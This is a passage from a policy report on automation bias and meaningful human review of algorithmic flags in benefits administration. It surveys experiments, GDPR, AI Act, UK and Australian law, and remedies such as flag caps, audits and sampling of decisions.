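Experienced professionals also rely more on advice when they are short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

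The number of harmful changes did not rise under time pressure. Pathologists reversed a correct first judgement after wrong advice in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (7 per cent each). These percentages are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so they are not comparable with the over-reliance figures above. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases on each side are too few to rule out chance. Some of the reversals may also have had nothing to do with the advice, since a pathologist may judge the same image differently the second time. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a similar rise in reliance, but it appears to analyse the same experiment and should not count as separate support.

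### Law students and court files

Of these experiments, the one closest to an official's work took place in a simulated court. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles. If a defendant does not respond to the lawsuit, the company that bought the debt can ask the court for a default judgment, and court staff check the paperwork. Only 6 per cent of defendants in the county's debt cases respond, so this check is often a defendant's only protection.

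The court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year. The researchers divided its attorneys' hours by the number of cases and estimated that each case gets about four minutes, although the average file has 55 pages and the attorney has to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. The research assistants who applied the full guidelines took 14.1 minutes per case. Spending that long on 30,000 cases would take about 5,000 more hours a year, roughly the work of four more attorneys with 100 productive hours a month each.

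In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training. Half of them used an AI assistant that flagged missing or inconsistent evidence and quoted the relevant passages. Students with the assistant were right about 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26 per cent less time per requirement. They followed some of its mistakes but caught most. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, so relying on its advice should improve average accuracy in this case.

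Every student had up to ten minutes per case, so the experiment cannot show what a shorter limit would have done. The court had refused none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The unaided students rejected 8 of the 11 cases with such defects in their own set. But the students also had a checklist and knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and they wrongly found a serious defect in 18 per cent of the sound cases. Some of the difference may come from the students' extra six minutes per case, but nobody can say how much.

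If a student ran out of time, the experiment's software marked the remaining requirements as satisfied by default, which favoured the company claiming the debt. A tighter limit would therefore have produced more wrong judgments against debtors even if students had checked just as carefully in the time they had.

### From minutes to months

None of these experiments put working benefits officials under a quota. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's public-sector experiments (2023) are closer in subject, but they did not vary time pressure. The evidence on how hurried officials treat flags therefore depends on how similar officials are to volunteers who diagnosed fictional aliens in a laboratory task.

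Officials may do better in some ways, because they know the rules and may care more about a real family than a volunteer cares about a bonus. Among the pathologists, those with more experience relied less on the AI. But the advice in the experiments was unusually easy to doubt, since the AI was wrong about half of the hotel reviews and gave bad advice for 40 per cent of the aliens. An official who finds one wrong flag in fifty has much less reason to keep checking, even though a family could lose its housing benefit because of that flag.

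The time limits in these experiments also differ from quotas. Rastogi's volunteers had to wait until the time ran out before moving on, so they gained nothing by answering early, whereas officials under a quota can use the time they save. The session in which volunteers treated aliens is closer to a quota, because they had to treat as many as they could in 20 minutes and the top performer in each group won $3. But all the evidence was still on one screen, so volunteers didn't have to choose, as Robodebt officers did, between closing a case today and waiting for payslips.

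Experiments with longer limits are rare. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build a web application with AI tools. But it assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used that assumption to test a new measure of reliance, so a higher score in the one-hour group would support the measure only if the assumption was true.

Months of work could weaken or strengthen the effect. Officials might learn which flags tend to be wrong and check those first, or they might learn that nobody complains when they confirm everything. The volunteers who kept hurrying after the timers disappeared had worked under time limits for only five minutes at a stretch. If a quota creates the same habit over several months, an agency that drops the quota may have to retrain its reviewers before they start reading the payslips again.

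## Legal requirements for meaningful review and whether they provide the time

An agency that overloads its reviewers may be breaking the law, but it is hard to say at what point. Most laws on automated decisions specify the powers and skills a reviewer must have but do not mention the time needed to use them.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Governments can authorise such decisions by law if they add safeguards. The article mentions a right to "human intervention" but does not mention time, workload, staffing or targets.

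The EU's official guidelines on Article 22 are meant to exclude token review. According to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, they require reviewers to have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, and to weigh it up instead of routinely applying it. A team leader who approves 400 flags with one click clearly fails this test. Hurried review is harder to classify, because the official with four minutes for the cleaner's file has the authority to dismiss the flag and the competence to read a payslip, but not enough time.

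In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case concerning SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. According to a government letter in the Dutch parliament's records, the ruling means that if the decision on an application depends mainly on such a score, the process counts as automated decision-making even when a person makes the final decision.

This test addresses the caseload problem more directly because it concerns what determines the outcome. If officials have four minutes to review a case and confirm whatever the software flags, the flag probably determines the outcome. But frequent agreement alone would not prove this to a court, and few agencies could say what their officials do when a flag is wrong.

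The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has applied this reasoning to risk selection, the method Toeslagen used. In October 2024, it concluded that agencies may select cases automatically without a specific law if they have first dealt with the risk of discrimination and an official then assesses the person's case with "meaningful human intervention" (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). It has since asked the tax administration for a plan, and in that request it refers to its own guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The guidance is "a tool for shaping and implementing" such review rather than a binding rule.

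The advice gives staffing a legal importance it lacked before. If a tax office loses so many reviewers that the rest simply confirm the selections, it may no longer have a legal basis for selecting people.

### Official advice that mentions time

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, tells organisations in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review". It explains that the time needed depends on the judgement involved. Checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking a rule.

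One of its examples is a system that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to override the result, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so a smaller caseload alone would have changed little in their offices.

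A follow-up, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), turns the advice into items an auditor could verify. Under the checklist, operators do no other work while reviewing and can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault. They also have "a maximum workload quota for each shift", whereas Robodebt's contractors described a minimum.

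The EDPS does not say what the maximum number of cases should be, and it calls the checklist a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. It wrote the checklist for EU institutions, which do not run national benefit systems.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act will cover many systems that national agencies use, but its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. High-risk systems include AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can override the output and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires agencies to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

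Neither article mentions time, caseloads or targets. A claimant's lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough colleagues to share the work. The agency could reply that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

The AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees would probably have fallen outside it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) concludes that both EU laws fall short on the quality of human oversight, which is plainly true with regard to caseloads.

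### The UK: a glance can count as no review

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The section on automated decisions does not mention reviewers' time, staffing or targets, though ministers may issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

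The intelligence services have a much easier test to meet. Their decisions are exempt from the rules on automation if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" the result. A team leader with 400 unread flags would meet this test, because it requires only the opportunity to intervene.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five criteria for meaningful review. A reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system, and take the relevant data into account. The list does not include time, but an official who has no time to open payslips cannot take them into account, so a four-minute review could fail the fifth criterion.

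The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who concentrates on the candidates a tool has rated green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated, although the manager made each one. It often saw signs of this habit when employers had many applications. A court might disagree, but this is the clearest official statement that a decision can legally count as solely automated if a person reviews it too hurriedly.

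An agency that fails the test can often keep making decisions the same way. The law restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, but otherwise the agency mainly has to explain the decision, let the person contest it and provide a human review on request. The cleaner would then get a human review only if she asked for one after receiving the letter.

That second review has a deadline but no minimum duration. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the agency must act on a request within one month, or three if the case is complex. As with the American deadlines for unemployment appeals, a surge of requests would leave less time for each unless the agency added staff.

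These details may change. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Its guidance on the subject was still "forthcoming" in mid-November, according to *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report by the Information Commission, which succeeded the ICO in September.

### Australia's missing framework

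Australia still has no legal framework for automated decisions, more than three years after the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise such decisions, some with safeguards and some without. It ran a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

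Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes its main provisions as openness about where agencies automate decisions, human oversight of high-risk decisions with a power to override them, and a fast right to review. Chaney gives the example of an algorithm whose decisions on aged-care funding were final for most of a year. A power to override would have directly addressed that removal of human review, but it would do less for an official who already has the power and no time to use it.

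A stricter rule already applies to new legislation. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts federal laws, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. A department must therefore tell parliament that it wants to automate a decision, but it doesn't have to say how many officials will check the results.

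### Can a duty to review make things worse?

In a survey of oversight policies published in a journal in 2022, Ben Green argues that laws requiring human review can do harm. Since people often can't do the checking these laws assign to them, he thinks the requirement gives false reassurance and makes faulty systems look legitimate. It also lets agencies and suppliers blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

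The usual reply is that review fails when organisations do not give reviewers what they need. The EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues: reviewers must have a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to use their judgement, and intentions that suit the role. It adds that the organisation must also give them enough time. In the child protection trial, injuries fell after workers received an algorithm's support, which is good evidence that people can use automated advice well in favourable conditions.

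But a law that requires a reviewer does not create those conditions. Michigan required a person to review every fraud accusation, yet the agency moved its investigators to other work in 2020. An agency that bought software to save staff also has a financial reason to neglect review. Some failures have nothing to do with time. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first.

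Under Green's proposal, an agency could still show before launch that reviewers catch most errors at 300 flags a day, then raise the number to 3,000. The evidence would have been accurate when submitted but would not apply to the new caseload, so a law based on his proposal would need to require new evidence whenever the caseload rose sharply.

The two sides disagree less about faulty systems than they appear to. The EDPS advises that a system needing frequent human correction should not be used until its makers fix it. Following that advice would have ruled out Robodebt. The disagreement matters more for systems that are usually right, such as a sound data match that fails when an employer changes its name. Careful review is worth having for those systems, and the practical question is how an agency can protect it.

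### Sending fewer flags

An agency can limit flags to the number its reviewers can examine properly. In the hypothetical housing office, 40 reviewers together have 12,000 minutes a day, enough for 480 flags at 25 minutes each. The software would send them the 480 strongest flags and drop the other 2,520 or hold them for a day with fewer flags.

Toeslagen did this with its risk model, but without review times its records can't show that the limit made reviews more careful.

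The main cost is uncollected money. If four in five of the dropped flags are right, the housing office gives up about 2,000 correct flags a day, although these would often be for the smaller or less certain overpayments. The people selected can also face long delays, as some did in the Netherlands. Capping each official's caseload doesn't avoid this choice, because it only replaces hurried reviews with a backlog unless the agency also limits the number of flags.

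### Rewarding accuracy instead of closures

Managers could check a sample of officials' decisions for accuracy instead of ranking officials by the number of cases they close. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this removes the reward for spending less time on accuracy. No agency in the earlier sections is known to have made this change, so the evidence is indirect. The patent study suggests that officials decide more carefully when a quota leaves them more time, but it did not test what happens without a quota.

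The accuracy check has to count mistakes in both directions, unlike the Nixon-era audits that Lipsky described.

Officials who take more care will close fewer cases. If the average review in the housing office rose from 20 minutes to 25, output would fall from 600 cases a day to 480. For someone whose rent depends on the decision, the resulting delay can be as harmful as an error. An agency could keep a limit on how long claimants wait and make managers responsible for providing enough staff to meet it, without giving each official a daily quota.

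### Logging review time

Case-management software can record when an official opens and decides a file, at little cost and with no delay for claimants. A manager could use the log to find very short reviews, which an average would hide, and send those files to a second reviewer.

Such data can be both useful and harmful. Cigna's records revealed how little time its doctors had, but they also counted toward the doctors' productivity scores. Officials who know that managers judge them by the log may hurry to match the average, or leave files open over lunch to appear careful. There is no good evidence yet that logging alone improves decisions.

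### How many decisions to re-examine

An agency that re-examines a random sample of decisions has to choose the sample size. Suppose one in ten of the housing office's confirmed flags is a mistake, but its managers don't know this. The number of files they need to re-examine depends on what they want to learn.

| Aim | Files | Hours at 25 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least one mistake, with 95% probability | 29 | 12 |
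| Distinguish a 10% error rate from a tolerable 5% | about 150 | 63 |
| Estimate the rate to within 3 points either way | about 385 | 160 |

The first figure comes from the chance that every file in the sample is sound. With a 10 per cent error rate, this chance is 0.9 for one file and 0.9 to the power of 29 for 29 files, or just under 5 per cent. If reviewers find no mistakes in 29 files, the true rate is therefore probably below 10 per cent. If they find one, managers know that mistakes happen but not how often.

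The second figure allows a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 20 per cent risk of missing the problem. The third comes from the standard formula for the margin of error:

files = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384

The office would need a second sample of the same kind for dismissed flags. Twenty-nine files from each of 40 officials would be far too few to rank the officials by accuracy, so the results are better suited to judging the office than individuals.

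These numbers hardly depend on how many decisions the office makes, so a fixed percentage is a poor rule. The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent of decision logs as an example. If the housing office fully re-examined 10 per cent of its 3,000 daily decisions, it would use 7,500 minutes a day, more than 60 per cent of its working time. An office that makes 100 decisions a year would re-examine only ten, and if its error rate were 10 per cent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of finding no mistakes.

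Second reviewers also need checking, as the many errors in Services Australia's recalculations suggest. If second reviewers catch every real mistake but wrongly object to 5 per cent of sound decisions, the agency will measure an error rate of 14.5 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. It can reduce this overestimate by having a third person settle disagreements.

The EDPS also suggests planting known errors among the cases and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. In a benefits office, the test cases would have to use fictional claimants so that nobody receives a false debt. This method directly measures whether officials notice wrong flags, though they may be more careful if they recognise the test cases.

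The ICO states that spot checks are not sufficient for meaningful involvement, because the decisions outside the sample receive no check. Staff could otherwise use those 160 hours to decide about 385 new cases, so the claimants in those cases would wait longer unless the agency paid for extra staff.

### Pausing debts and penalties during a backlog

Under the last measure, the agency sends no debt notices, takes no money and stops no payments on the basis of a flag until someone has properly reviewed it. The state, rather than the claimant, then loses money when there are too few reviewers.

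Australia has shown that a long pause is possible. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some of the harshest automated penalties for unemployed people were due to resume in late October 2026, more than two years after the government began suspending them. It suspended them because of a faulty IT system and failures to implement social security policy, not because of a backlog. The department pointed to IT changes and better guidance and training, but advocates said the government had not shown that it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions. The case therefore provides no evidence that a pause makes later reviews more careful.

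A pause can also hurt people who were flagged correctly. If the cleaner is receiving £50 a week too much, six months of waiting adds £1,300 to her debt. The agency could tell her about the mismatch straight away and let her correct her claim, but take no money until an official has checked the file. It could also waive any overpayment that builds up because of its own delay.

The pause has to cover new claims as well as existing payments, because the wait for review itself harmed families whose new benefits Toeslagen held back. An agency could pay such claims provisionally, but if it later asked for the money back, some families would be unable to repay it.
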